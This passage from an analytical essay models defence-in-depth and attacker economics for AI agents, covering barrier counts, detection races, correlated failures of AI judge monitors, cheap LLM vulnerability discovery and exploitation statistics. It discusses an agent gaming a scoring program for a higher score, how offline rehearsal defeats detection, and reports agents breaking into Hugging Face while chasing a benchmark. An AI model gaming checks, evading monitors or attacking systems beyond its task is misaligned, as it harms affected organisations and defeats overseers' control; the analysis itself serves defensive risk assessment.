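Barriers can also be useful even if they all eventually fail. In what Lohn calls a delay strategy, they slow the attacker down until the defender can find and remove it. In his simplest model, the attacker breaks barriers at a steady rate while the defender finds and repairs them. The number of broken barriers levels off at the ratio of the time the defender takes to discover and repair one to the time the attacker takes to find and break one. If the defender needs ten days and the attacker needs one, about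 ten barriers are broken at any time, so the defender needs more than ten in total. The defender can therefore be much slower than the attacker and still win. But with a hundred attackers, the defender would need about a thousand barriers, and Lohn calls this approach untenable for organisations that face many threats.

The model also assumes that a broken barrier remains visible until someone repairs it, but an attacker who covers their tracks can be detected only while working on the current barrier. Lohn gives the chance of passing n barriers unnoticed in this way as exp(−λτn), where λ is the rate at which the defender discovers an attack in progress and τ is the time each barrier takes. If discovery takes ten days on average and each barrier takes one day, λτ is 0.1. The attacker has a 37% chance of passing ten barriers unnoticed, and the defender needs 46 barriers to reduce that chance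 to 1%.

AI could make both sides faster. If they speed up equally, λτ and the chance that a single attack succeeds stay the same, but the attacker can make more attacks per year. Lohn finds that a few extra barriers can offset this. A change in relative speed matters more. If only the attacker becomes twice as fast, λτ halves, and the defender needs twice as many barriers for the same protection against one attack. Defenders can restore some of the delay by requiring human approval for risky actions or locking accounts after failed logins. Lohn also notes that attackers often move slowly to avoid setting off alerts.

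### The race between success and detection

For an agent that can try, fail and try again, the number of attempts may matter more than the time they take. The following calculation is original and not part of Lohn's work. It considers one barrier. Each attempt succeeds with probability s. If an attempt fails, defenders notice it with probability q and stop the agent permanently. Otherwise the agent is back where it started and tries again. Its overall chance of success, P, therefore satisfies

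P = s + (1 − s)(1 − q)P,

which rearranges to

P = s/(s + (1 − s)q).

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (s) and a 5% chance of detection (q), the attacker's chance of succeeding before being detected (P) is 17%. With no detection and unlimited retries, as in a simulator, P is 100% for any s above zero.

| Success rate per attempt | No detection | 1% detection | 5% detection | 50% detection | 100% detection |
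|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 9% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 17% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 100% | 92% | 69% | 18% | 10% |

When both rates are small, P depends almost entirely on the ratio between them. If they are equal, the agent succeeds about half the time, even if each attempt rarely works. A low success rate per attempt is therefore reassuring only if the detection rate is much higher. If a better agent raised s from 1% to 10%, defenders would have to increase the share of failed attempts they notice from 5% to about 55% to keep P at 17%.

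The formula assumes that a successful attempt does its harm before anyone can respond. If defenders can stop or reverse a success they notice, P is multiplied by 1 − q. At a detection rate of 5%, this lowers P only from 17% to 16%.

A limit on retries helps even without detection. If s is 1% and there is no detection, an agent has a 10% chance of succeeding within ten attempts and a 63% chance within a hundred. With 5% detection, its chance is 8% within ten attempts, and within a hundred it is almost the 17% it would have with unlimited attempts. A strict limit is therefore useful in both cases, but a loose one adds little where detection already works.

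Catching one agent may not prevent a later one from succeeding. If a company replaces each agent it catches with a fresh copy and leaves the barrier as it was, there is an 84% chance that at least one of ten successive copies succeeds. Repairing the barrier after the first detection would avoid this.

The detection rate probably varies greatly between tasks. An automated system can easily flag repeated failed logins. But in the shipping example, running the scoring program is part of the agent's job, so a failed attempt to cheat may look like an ordinary version of the software that scored badly. q may therefore be close to zero while the agent searches for a trick, in which case detection depends on whether an engineer examines the finished software.

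Networks built for testing AI attackers usually have nobody responding to the attacks. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added AI defenders, the attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the network. The defenders also strengthened the machines, so the fall reflects a lower s as well as a higher q.

### Attackers who learn from failure

In Lohn's most demanding model, once an attacker has beaten a barrier, it stays beaten for that attacker until the defender notices the attacker and repairs everything. The attacker can therefore defeat the barriers one at a time rather than all in a single attempt.

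Beating a barrier takes an average of (1 − s)/s failed attempts before the first success, so n barriers take n(1 − s)/s. In the notation used above, Lohn's formula for the chance that at least one of N attackers gets through unnoticed is

L = 1 − (1 − (1 − q)^(n(1 − s)/s))ᴺ.

His example has 100,000 attackers and 15 barriers. Each barrier takes 20 attempts on average, so s is 5%, and the detection rate is also 5%. An attacker who fails 285 times, the average, has less than a one in two million chance of never being detected. The chance that at least one of the 100,000 attackers gets through is 4.4%.

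This calculation assumes every attacker fails the average number of times. Some will be lucky and beat several barriers on early attempts, leaving the defender few failures to detect. The race formula allows for that luck. It gives an attacker a 51% chance of passing each barrier and about a one in 22,000 chance of passing all 15, roughly 100 times the chance under Lohn's method. With 100,000 attackers, the risk of at least one breach is about 99% rather than 4.4%.

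Lohn's general conclusion still holds after the correction, because 22 barriers would bring the risk back to about 4%, and 30 would reduce it to 0.02%. Keeping 15 barriers and doubling the detection rate to 10% would lower the risk to about 1%. But a defender who relied on the original figure would have about a third fewer barriers than needed.

The result is more sensitive to how quickly attackers learn. Lohn mentions an extreme case in which every barrier holds on the first attempt and fails on the second. An attacker then needs only 30 attempts to get through 15 barriers and, with a 5% chance of detection per attempt, has a 21% chance of doing so unnoticed. With ten such attackers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 91%. If AI agents learn this quickly, 15 barriers are far too few to stop even a small number of them.

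Lohn also assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, because defenders might overhear them. Copies of one agent working for the same operator might have less reason to avoid sharing. If they pooled their discoveries, catching one copy would no longer erase its progress unless the defender also repaired the barriers. Lohn also leaves out an effect that would help the defender, which is that a repair made after one attack may stop other attackers too.

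### Barriers with shared weaknesses

Multiplying failure rates is valid only if barriers fail independently. Two password checks are not independent if one stolen password passes both. Lohn's 2019 paper represents this with a dependence factor f, which multiplies the failure rate of each barrier after the first:

L = 1 − (1 − fⁿ⁻¹pⁿ)ᴺ.

If f is 1.5, a barrier that normally fails 43% of the time fails about 65% of the time once the previous ones have failed. The chance that at least one of five attacks gets through ten barriers then rises from 0.1% to about 4%. Bringing it back to 0.1% takes 19 barriers, and keeping it there against five million attacks takes about 50 instead of 27.

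A weakness shared by every barrier puts a lower limit on the risk. If there is a 1% chance that an attacker can obtain an administrator's password that opens every barrier, adding more barriers that accept the same password can't bring the risk below 1%.

Whether safeguards fail independently or together can make a very large difference when the target failure rate is very low. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives a one in ten billion chance that a set of AI safety techniques would all fail if their failures were independent. Five techniques that each fail 1% of the time would reach that figure. If they always failed together, the chance would be 1%, a hundred million times higher. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish independence when the required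 failure rates are so low. Directly confirming a rate of one in ten billion would take tens of billions of trials.

Where researchers have been able to measure independence, they have often found that it fails. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two universities separately write 27 programs to the same specification for a missile-defence system. Each program was very reliable, and six never failed in a million tests. But more than one program failed in 1,255 of the tests, about ten times the roughly 126 that independence would predict. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. Several students, across both universities, had made the same subtle mistakes in geometry and numerical calculation. Separate teams can evidently share a weakness simply because the same parts of a problem are hard for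 everyone.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested barriers of a kind that companies use with AI agents. A fixed set of rules or an AI judge decides whether to allow an agent's action before it goes ahead. Yang ran one set of rules and four AI judges on 1,119 example actions, of which 560 were harmful enough to block. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. Both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent, which gives a dependence factor of about 4.7. The rules missed 13.4%, and the rules and one of these judges both missed the same 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected under independence.

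These results support combining different kinds of barrier over adding more of the same kind. When Yang counted a referral to a human reviewer as a miss, all four judges together were equivalent to only about 1.65 independent barriers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research suggesting that the problem may grow, because AI models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable.

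Barriers of different kinds must still be relevant to the attack. In a set of examples mainly about cloud systems, which the rules did not target, they missed 53% of the harmful actions. Yang also found no clear dependence between the rules and the judges but could not establish that they were independent. Nobody in the study tried to find actions that every barrier would miss. A capable agent might, so its chance of getting through could be much higher than 1.3%.

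Stricter judges have a drawback too, since they may flag more harmless actions. Claude Sonnet 5, used as a judge, missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions and wrongly flagged 4 of the 379 harmless ones. The earlier Sonnet 4.6 missed only 21 but wrongly flagged 76. A company that blocked a fifth of its agents' harmless actions might soon be tempted to make the judge less strict.

### Searching without alerting the target

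The race formula applies only to attempts that defenders have a chance to notice. An attacker can download published code and search it for flaws on a private machine, failing as often as necessary. Even *The Defenders Dilemma is a Myth*, which argues that attackers risk exposure throughout an attack, accepts that defenders cannot detect one phase. For offline search, q is zero and only time and money limit retries. Detection starts to matter when the attacker uses the finished exploit on the live system.

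Preparing exploits in advance can remove most of the protection that repeated detection provides. Suppose an attack has to pass three barriers, each attempt on a barrier has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 5% chance of being noticed, and defenders can stop any attempt they notice, even a successful one. An attacker who does all the searching on the live system has a 0.4% chance of getting through. If the attacker prepares reliable exploits for two of the barriers in advance, the chance rises to 14%. With all three prepared, it is 86%, because defenders get only three chances to notice the attack.

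The 86% figure assumes that the attacker's copy matches the live system exactly. The two may differ, because organisations configure the same software differently and add private code, passwords and human approval steps, which an attacker can't fully rehearse against. If each prepared exploit had a 50% chance of working on the live system, and a failure ended the attack, the figure would fall to 11%.

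An agent may be able to rehearse even when its target is not public. In the shipping example, an agent with permission to read the scoring program can look for mistakes in it without submitting anything. An agent that learned a trick over millions of simulated attempts in training may also need only one live attempt, if the trick still works. The company could make rehearsal harder by keeping the final test orders secret and running them on a system the agent can't read.

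## Economic models: which flaws are worth using

The worked example for a million lines of code assumed that one reachable vulnerability in ten was worth using. This share was a guess, but it had a large effect on the result. Economic models are meant to explain what determines that share. Most of them describe criminals who attack for money.

### Why most people escape harm

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Microsoft security researchers Florêncio and Herley try to explain why most internet users escape harm each year, an outcome weakest-link reasoning would not predict.

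Part of the answer is that there are too few attackers. Herley notes that if two million people attacked the internet's then two billion users, there would still be a thousand users for every attacker. Weakest-link reasoning assumes an attacker who keeps trying different methods on one person until something works, but hardly anyone faces an attacker like that.

The larger part is that a mass attack has to be profitable on average, a condition that Herley writes as

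E{G} − C > 0,

where E{G} is the average gain per attack, including the attacks that fail, and C is the average cost, including the cost of finding victims and turning access into money. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack costs ten cents per person and works on one person in 10,000, who loses $500. The average gain is then five cents. An attacker who tried it on a million people would spend $100,000 to steal $50,000. A hundred of those people have a weakness that would cost them $500, but they are safe because the attack as a whole loses money.

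Florêncio and Herley call this a sum-of-effort defence because the attacker's return depends on everyone's combined precautions, not those of the most careless person. If people in the example were less careful and the attack worked on one in 4,000, the average gain would be 12.5 cents and the attack would be profitable. Careful users therefore protect careless ones, unless the attacker can tell in advance who the hundred vulnerable people are.

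Herley's 2010 paper *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes attacks whose total cost hardly depends on the number of victims, such as spam, from those that need separate work for each victim. An attacker who researches each victim reaches far fewer people, and so has to choose people with much more to steal. Even a little extra work can make a mass attack unprofitable. Roitzsch's *Plight of the Targeted Attacker* (2010) gives an example from Herley's work in which personalising a mass attack makes it 4.5 times as effective, but pays only if it adds less than $0.00002 to the cost per target, which is too little to pay a human to do the work.

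### Finding viable targets

A *viable target* is one from which an attacker would gain more than the attack costs. Attackers usually can't see who is viable, so they rely on signs such as a person's occupation or address. Herley calculates that if a fraction d of the population is viable and a fraction T of attacks must succeed to cover costs, the signs must be about T/d times as common among viable targets as among everyone else. When one target in 10,000 is viable and one attack in 20 must succeed, that ratio is 0.05/0.0001, or 500.

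In a population of a million, this means that 100 people are viable. If half of them show the sign, the attacker has 50 good prospects and can afford 1,000 attacks in total. At most 950 of the other 999,900 people can show the sign, which is fewer than one in a thousand. (The exact ratio is 526, because Herley's formula is an approximation.)

Few tests are that good. Herley compares the attacker's problem with breast cancer screening, where a positive mammogram is about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer as among those without it. A sign that accurate would be enough for this attacker only if at least one person in about 280 were viable. Doctors also have millions of past cases to learn from, whereas an attacker has to find victims before learning what they have in common.

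An attacker can be more selective, but then misses most of the viable targets. In Herley's example, one target in 100,000 is viable and one attack in ten must succeed, so the attacker can profitably attack fewer than 1% of the viable targets. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, a version of his article, concludes that a tenfold drop in the density of viable targets generally cuts the attacker's return more than tenfold.

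One of his examples exaggerates the difficulty. He imagines a sign that is right 90% of the time when 1% of targets are viable, and calculates that it would be right only 0.09% of the time if one in 100,000 were. This assumes that accuracy falls in proportion to density, which is approximately correct only for signs that are usually wrong. By Bayes' theorem, a sign that raises the odds of viability from 1 to 99 to 9 to 1 multiplies them by 891. If one target in 100,000 is viable, the same multiplier gives a probability of about 0.9%, or one in 113.

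That is ten times Herley's figure. An attacker who needs one success in 20 would still lose money at that rate, but one who needs only one in 200 would not, so the conclusion depends on how much each failed attempt costs the attacker.

### Gains that the victim can reverse

A thief who gets into a bank account may still make no money from it because, as Herley explains, banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. Thieves therefore recruit "money mules", who receive the stolen money and send it on by a method that banks can't reverse. Each mule is useful only once or twice, so the supply of mules limits the business more than the supply of passwords does. Herley thinks this explains why stolen bank credentials reportedly sell for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts.

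Reversing the harm from attacks changes which flaws are worth using, even if it repairs none of them. Suppose an attack costs $20 and one in 20 succeeds, so each success costs the attacker $400. Stealing $2,000 each time is very profitable, but if the bank recovers the money in 80% of cases, the average gain per success falls to $400 and the profit disappears. Irreversible harm is therefore worse for the victim and also gives a thief more reason to attack.

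Success can also reduce the value of what attackers steal. Roitzsch notes that infected computers are worth less when they are plentiful, and that stolen bank credentials fall in price as their supply grows if money mules are scarce. Herley cites prices of $100 to $180 for access to a thousand infected machines, or 10 to 18 cents each.

These figures are old, and criminals have since found better ways to make money. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, so the attacker does not need a buyer for the data. Cryptocurrency transfers are also generally irreversible. *Failure got cheap*, a 2026 blog post by lucavauda, cites an estimate that North Korea stole $2.02 billion of cryptocurrency in 2025. By comparison, Herley cited research that put the worldwide revenue of all spammers at tens of millions of dollars a year. The difficulty of making money from an attack still limits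 attackers, but how much it limits them depends on the payment systems of the day.

### Repairing the weakest link after an attack

An attacker who has one working exploit for a program may have little reason to acquire another. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams show that when exploits have a large initial cost, mass attackers will tend to use only one vulnerability per software version and prefer vulnerabilities that are easy to exploit. They report that data on real attacks support these predictions.

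This makes it harder to interpret the small share of flaws that attackers use. Both sides of the dispute would expect a small share, since an attacker who needs only one flaw will leave the others alone even if they would work. A better test of whether the unused flaws are usable is whether the attacker switches to one of them after defenders repair the flaw in use. If that happens soon after the repair, defenders have removed the attacker's cheapest option but the system is still exploitable.

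Böhme and Moore modelled this sequence in *The Iterated Weakest Link* (2009). An attacker repeatedly picks the weakest point in a system. The defender, unsure which point is weakest, decides what to protect in advance and what to repair after an attack. They found that it can be rational to leave some points unprotected at first, even when good defences are available, because the defender learns from each attack where to spend money. The best policy depends on how much the defender knows beforehand and how much extra a late repair costs.

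As a simplified example, suppose a company has ten weak points that cost $10,000 each to repair. Attackers would profit from attacking three of them, but the company doesn't know which three. Repairing all ten in advance costs $100,000. If the company waits, it pays for three attacks and three repairs. If each attack causes a loss of $15,000, waiting costs $75,000 and is the better policy. If each causes a loss of $50,000, waiting costs $180,000 and is much worse.

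Late repairs often cost more. Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, points out that once a product is released, its maker may have to adapt a fix to several older versions and persuade customers to install it. If this extra work doubled the cost of each late repair in the example, waiting would cost $105,000 even with the smaller loss, and the company would do better to repair everything first.

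The policy also works only if the company survives the first loss and discovers how it happened. A bank can learn about its defences from a modest fraud, but a company can't learn this way if the first attack destroys its only copy of vital records or goes unnoticed. When the first failure would be catastrophic, Böhme and Moore's result doesn't support waiting, and the weakest link matters as much as in the traditional argument.

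### Cheaper search and neglected systems

Until recently, the cost of finding flaws protected many poorly made programs. Carlini, a security researcher, and his co-authors argued in 2025 that large language models (LLMs), the technology behind most current AI agents, would remove this protection. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple equation for the value of an attack:

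value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit.

Much of the work of attacking a program is the same whether it has a thousand users or a million, because the attacker must first understand the program. Popular programs are harder to attack, but the larger number of victims more than makes up for the difficulty, so criminals have concentrated on popular software. Carlini and colleagues add that honest researchers also neglect obscure programs, which rarely offer rewards or recognition for finding flaws, so these programs may contain many simple flaws that nobody has looked for.

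Suppose an exploit costs $1,000 to develop and earns an average of 25 cents per user. It is profitable only if the program has more than 4,000 users. If AI cuts the development cost to $20, the threshold falls to 80 users. An attack on a program with 1,000 users would then make $230 instead of losing $750.

To test whether LLMs could find such flaws, Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the source code of 200 Chrome browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model flagged 54 as vulnerable, and the researchers confirmed 19 of these by hand, three with high-severity vulnerabilities and 16 with medium-severity ones. They reported the problems to the developers, only one of whom replied and fixed the extension.

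Almost a tenth of the extensions therefore had a confirmed vulnerability, and the true share may be higher because nobody looked for vulnerabilities the model missed. But the model could not produce working exploits, and nearly two thirds of its reports were wrong. The researchers cautioned that this was not a rigorous study. The experiment supports the claim that finding vulnerabilities in neglected software had become cheap, but not that carrying out a whole attack had.

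Models have improved greatly since then. Sistany cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that its Claude Mythos Preview model could, when told to, find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. He notes that access to the model was restricted, so the result shows that the capability exists but not what it would cost an ordinary criminal.

Cheaper attacks also weaken Herley's argument about finding targets, because an attacker who spends less per attempt can afford more failures. The table below extends his example. One target in 10,000 is viable, and a successful attack earns $2,000.

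| Cost per attack | Success rate needed | How much commoner the sign must be among viable targets |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 in 20 | 526 times |
| $10 | 1 in 200 | 50 times |
| $1 | 1 in 2,000 | 5 times |
| $0.20 | 1 in 10,000 | No sign needed |

At $1 per attack, an attacker could profit by choosing targets using a sign much less accurate than a mammogram. Below 20 cents, the attacker could profit even by choosing targets at random. Herley's calculation is valid at each price, but its reassuring conclusion holds only when attacks are expensive.

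Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that attacks by AI agents on thousands of targets can be profitable even if only a small share succeed. They add that an attacker who breaks into a neglected system may be able to use it to reach a more valuable one. If so, valuing a flaw only by how many people use the program would understate its worth.

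Failed exploits can reduce an attacker's profit by a larger percentage than they reduce income. Carlini and colleagues write that if 10% of attempted exploits fail because the model has imagined a flaw, the value falls by only 10%. In their equation, however, a failure reduces the income but not the cost. If an attack costs $80 and would otherwise bring in $100, a 10% drop in income halves the profit, from $20 to $10. Their claim is nearly right only when attempts cost very little compared with what they earn.

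Some attacks were still too expensive in 2025. Carlini and colleagues found that searching half a million emails for sensitive information with inexpensive models would cost $60 to $100. That is at least $0.00012 per email, six times the limit in Roitzsch's example for personalising a mass attack. But the models found about twice as many passwords as conventional software did, so AI can raise the gain from an attack as well as lower its cost.

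lucavauda thinks Carlini and colleagues put too much emphasis on obscure targets. At about $20 per attempt, a figure the post derives from Anthropic's reported costs, the main question becomes how many attempts an attacker can afford, and popular software is still the biggest prize. The post cites a broker offering up to $7 million for a set of exploits that takes over an iPhone. Such a price also suggests that these exploits remain scarce, since a buyer would have no reason to pay millions for something that anyone could find for a few thousand dollars. Evidence that attackers have moved to smaller targets is limited so far. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* claims an exponential rise in exploits of smaller projects, but the company sells security services and has an interest in that conclusion.

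Defenders can use the same cheap search, but they must also repair what they find. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) distinguishes vulnerabilities that a maintainer has confirmed from those with a credible path to an attack, and many of an AI model's reports may fit neither category. Sorting the reports takes work even when none needs a repair. Sistany argues that organisations tend to make the cheap repairs first and postpone fixing flaws in a system's basic design, which are often more useful to attackers. Some very valuable flaws are easy to fix, but where he is right, fixing half of a system's known flaws would reduce the expected number of usable flaws by less than half.

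Some official security judgements also depend on how difficult an attack is. Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying product security, allows a product to pass with known vulnerabilities if exploiting them would take more time, expertise or other resources than the assumed attacker has. Sistany observes that evaluators revisit a certificate when the product changes or the certificate expires, but not when attacks become easier. A vulnerability that was safe to ignore because an expert needed six months to exploit it may become dangerous if a model can do so in a day.

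### An agent with a fixed goal and one target

Herley accepts that if attacks cost nothing or the prize were unlimited, the profit condition would not rule out any attacks, and defenders would have to block them all. He thinks neither is true of ordinary crime, because if attacks were free, criminals would attack everyone all the time. He also notes that attackers with no interest in money, such as someone defacing a company's website to embarrass it, often achieve their aim as soon as they gain access, without needing a money mule.

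The agent trying to raise the score of its shipping software resembles this second kind of attacker. It doesn't have to search a population for a viable target, because the company has assigned it one. It doesn't have to sell anything, because its goal is the score itself. The company also pays for its computing time. The agent therefore avoids most of the costs that protect ordinary internet users, so Florêncio and Herley's explanation of why so few people are hacked gives little reason to think that the agent will leave a flaw unexploited.

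The agent still has a cost that the models of crime mostly leave out, which is that cheating competes with doing the job properly. Let V be the value to the agent of a high score, h its chance of getting one honestly, s its chance of getting one by using a flaw, and c the extra cost of using the flaw, including the risk of detection. If the agent simply maximises its expected gain, it will use the flaw when

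sV − c > hV.

Suppose s is 60%. If honest work succeeds 90% of the time, the flaw isn't worth using even when c is zero. If honest work succeeds only 5% of the time, the flaw is worth using as long as c is less than 55% of V. The same flaw can therefore be worth using when the task is hard but not when it is easy, so a company that sets an impossible target makes more flaws worth using even if the scoring program stays the same.

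Reversal can also work on an agent, but its timing matters. If an engineer checks the software before accepting the score, the agent gains nothing by using stored answers. But if the score feeds automatically into the agent's training, it may have reinforced the cheating before anyone checks.

The argument about averages also partly applies to training. Training strengthens behaviour that earns more reward across many tasks, so a trick that works on only one task in a million will get little reinforcement. General tricks are more likely to persist, much as criminals prefer attacks that work on many people. But a capable agent may be able to work out an exploit for its current task that never appeared in training. Carlini and colleagues expect the same ability to let criminals tailor attacks to individual victims at low cost.

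None of these calculations shows that a real agent will behave like this. Developers train agents to follow rules, and an agent that is reluctant to break them may leave a profitable flaw alone. That reluctance would be part of c in the formula, but its size cannot be derived from economic theory. At least one group of agents did attack a real company with no prospect of profit. Sistany reports that the OpenAI models that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were pursuing a benchmark score and that nobody had told them to attack anything. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards for that test, so the case is weak evidence of how often agents would do this in normal use.

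## Field data on which flaws are found and used

Attackers exploit only a minority of known flaws, as the economic models predict. The records mainly cover human attackers and vulnerabilities listed in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, the standard public list. The catalogue would not include a flaw such as a scoring program that reuses its test orders.

### How few known vulnerabilities attackers use

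Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 vulnerabilities with new evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published in that period. The ratio peaked at 2.7% in late 2023, and his growth figures imply about 1.8% for the second half of 2025. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on exploited vulnerabilities, so his count should be checked against others.

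The ratio of exploited to published vulnerabilities fell because published vulnerabilities grew by 45% in six months, while newly exploited ones grew by only 10%. About 200 vulnerabilities were attacked within 31 days of publication, much the same as in 2024 and 2025. If a shortage of known flaws had been limiting attackers, the increase should have led to more early attacks. Something else probably limited them, such as the work of building exploits or the number of profitable targets, though most of the additional vulnerabilities may also have been minor.

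The 1.4% is not the share of vulnerabilities that attackers will ever use, because the 495 include many old ones. The full version of the study, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), shows that attackers used 116 of the 495 on or before the day of publication and another 75 within a month. But 148, or 30%, had been public for more than a year before any evidence of exploitation appeared, and 55 of those for more than four years. Some vulnerabilities published in 2026 will also first be attacked long after publication.

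*A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, from the research firm Cyentia, gives a higher figure. About 6% of the 237,687 published vulnerabilities it covers had shown signs of exploitation at some point. Many of these had been public long enough to attract an attacker eventually, whereas Garrity's ratio covers six months of new cases.

This difference matters because the number of vulnerabilities published each year has grown quickly. If it had stayed constant, late attacks on old vulnerabilities would make up for the attacks still to come on new ones. But if the number doubles in a year and attackers take a year to start using a vulnerability, the half-yearly ratio is only half the share they will eventually use. The two studies also detect exploitation differently. Cyentia used 8.6 million observations from a global network of contributors, while Garrity relied on the first report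 from any of 79 sources.

Academic estimates vary even more. Allodi (2018), in *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk*, cites research estimating that about 15% of vulnerabilities are exploited, with a lower share among newer ones. Allodi and colleagues cite studies in which only about 100 of 50,000 vulnerabilities carried a real risk of attack.

| Source | What it compares | Share |
|---|---|---|
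| Allodi and colleagues | Vulnerabilities with a real risk of attack, out of all reported | 0.2% |
| Garrity | Newly exploited vulnerabilities, relative to the number published in the same six months | 1.4% |
| Cyentia | Vulnerabilities ever seen under attack, out of all published | 6% |
| Allodi | Exploited vulnerabilities, out of those disclosed | 15% |

The highest of the four estimates is 75 times the lowest, but all four describe a small minority. Attackers also use the flaws within that minority very unevenly. Allodi reports that the top 10% of vulnerabilities account for 90% of attacks. Another study looked at 20 zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that attackers use before defenders know about them. Two were used in millions of attacks, and most of the others in only a few dozen.

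Counts of exploited vulnerabilities depend on who collects the data. VulnCheck runs vulnerable machines to observe attacks, and it saw attackers use 61 of the 495 vulnerabilities on them. Only 12 of those 61 were in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

The number of published vulnerabilities can also change without any change in the software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used to group many of the bugs it found itself under a single CVE entry. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes three entries that covered 316 bugs in one release. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla now publishes a separate entry for each such bug. They warn against using CVE counts alone to measure security, because companies don't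 have to publish entries for vulnerabilities they discover internally. If other companies follow Mozilla, the share of published vulnerabilities that are exploited will fall even if attackers don't change their behavior.

Researchers can predict fairly well which vulnerabilities attackers will exploit. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates each day how likely each vulnerability is to be exploited. Cyentia found that flagging vulnerabilities with a score of at least 0.1 catches 80% of those that are exploited, and that half of the flagged ones are exploited. In one comparison, using the scores to decide what to fix addressed 93% of the risk, while fixing the most severe vulnerabilities addressed 37% for the same amount of repair work.

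Allodi studied a Russian criminal market from the inside and found that when the price of an exploit doubled, the odds of mass attacks on the vulnerability it targeted roughly halved.

### Vulnerabilities found with AI

Poireault's figure of 1% comes from Garrity's study, in which attackers had used 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery. Garrity concludes that there is no sign that these are more dangerous than other vulnerabilities. But with only 14 cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%. The comparison with 1.4% is also uneven, because that ratio includes new attacks on vulnerabilities published years ago, while AI-assisted discovery is so recent that attackers have had little time to use most of the vulnerabilities it has found.

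Somebody reported each of the 1,061 vulnerabilities, usually so that the software's maker could fix it. An attacker who finds a vulnerability with AI has no reason to announce it, and investigators who discover the attack may never learn that AI was involved. The count is therefore better evidence of the flaws that defenders find first than of what attackers can do with the same tools.

Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. By Garrity's count, 126 of them had become published CVE entries and attackers had used one.

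One of the 126 published vulnerabilities was exploited, a rate of 0.8%. Dividing by all 23,019 findings would not give an exploitation rate, because attackers cannot look up the 22,893 without a published entry, and some of those may be duplicates or mistakes.

Garrity thinks the danger has been "overhyped". He notes that Anthropic's public ledger of findings has stayed at 1,611 entries since its launch in May 2026, even though more than 150 findings have passed the company's disclosure deadline. But the ledger could also have stalled because people are finding flaws faster than they can fix them. In that case, the unfixed flaws remain open to anyone else who discovers them.

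Attackers have also started exploiting the software that AI systems run on. Garrity identified 28 exploited vulnerabilities in AI products, including tools for building and running agents. An agent running on such a tool might be able to reach some of the same flaws.

### The work-averse attacker

The model by Allodi and colleagues describes a criminal who keeps using an old exploit until it stops paying. An exploit initially works on a fraction θ of N machines. Owners patch their machines at a rate λ, so the number still open to attack after time t is

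N × θ × exp(−λt).

Developing a new exploit takes a lot of work up front, so an attacker does it only if the exploit opens enough additional machines. Suppose 10,000 machines run version 7 of a program and another 10,000 run version 8. An attacker with a working exploit for version 7 gains almost nothing from a second exploit for that version, because it opens the same machines. An exploit for version 8 would double the number of machines the attacker can break into. The model therefore predicts that attackers will use one exploit per version and wait a long time before adding another.

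The researchers tested these predictions on records from Symantec's security software, collected in 2013 and covering up to three years of attacks on more than a million computers. They looked at pairs of successive attacks on similar machines. The dataset had about 2.3 million observations, but these came from fewer than 1,500 distinct attack signatures, the patterns the software uses to recognise an attack.

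In all four kinds of software examined, the second attack most often targeted the same vulnerability as the first. An attack on a new vulnerability became more likely than a repeat only after about 800 days. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit.

The evidence was more mixed for the model's prediction that attackers move to a different software version more often than they use a second vulnerability in the same version. This held for plug-ins, but the two were about equally common for server software, and the reverse was true for Internet Explorer.

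A single pair of Internet Explorer vulnerabilities caused that result. The exploit code for the two was almost identical, so the second exploit took very little work to make. When the researchers removed the pair, the predicted order returned. Seeing the results and then removing a case that contradicts the model is weak support for it, but their explanation is plausible. It also makes the low rate of use less reassuring, because attackers used the extra flaw when doing so took almost no work.

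Security theory traditionally assumes an attacker who will eventually exploit anything exploitable. In the model, this is the special case in which new exploits take no work to produce. The Symantec data come from a time when skilled people had to write exploits by hand. If AI removes most of that work, attackers may no longer stop at one exploit per version.

The results also call for caution because the regression with all the researchers' variables explains only about 13% of the variation in the number of machines attacked. The researchers also could not identify individual attackers, so they could not rule out that only a few people had the skill to write exploits. They doubt this because several sellers competed in criminal markets.

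The model also excludes targeted attackers, and an agent with one assigned target is more like them than like mass attackers. Allodi doubts that probabilities estimated from mass attacks mean much for targeted ones.

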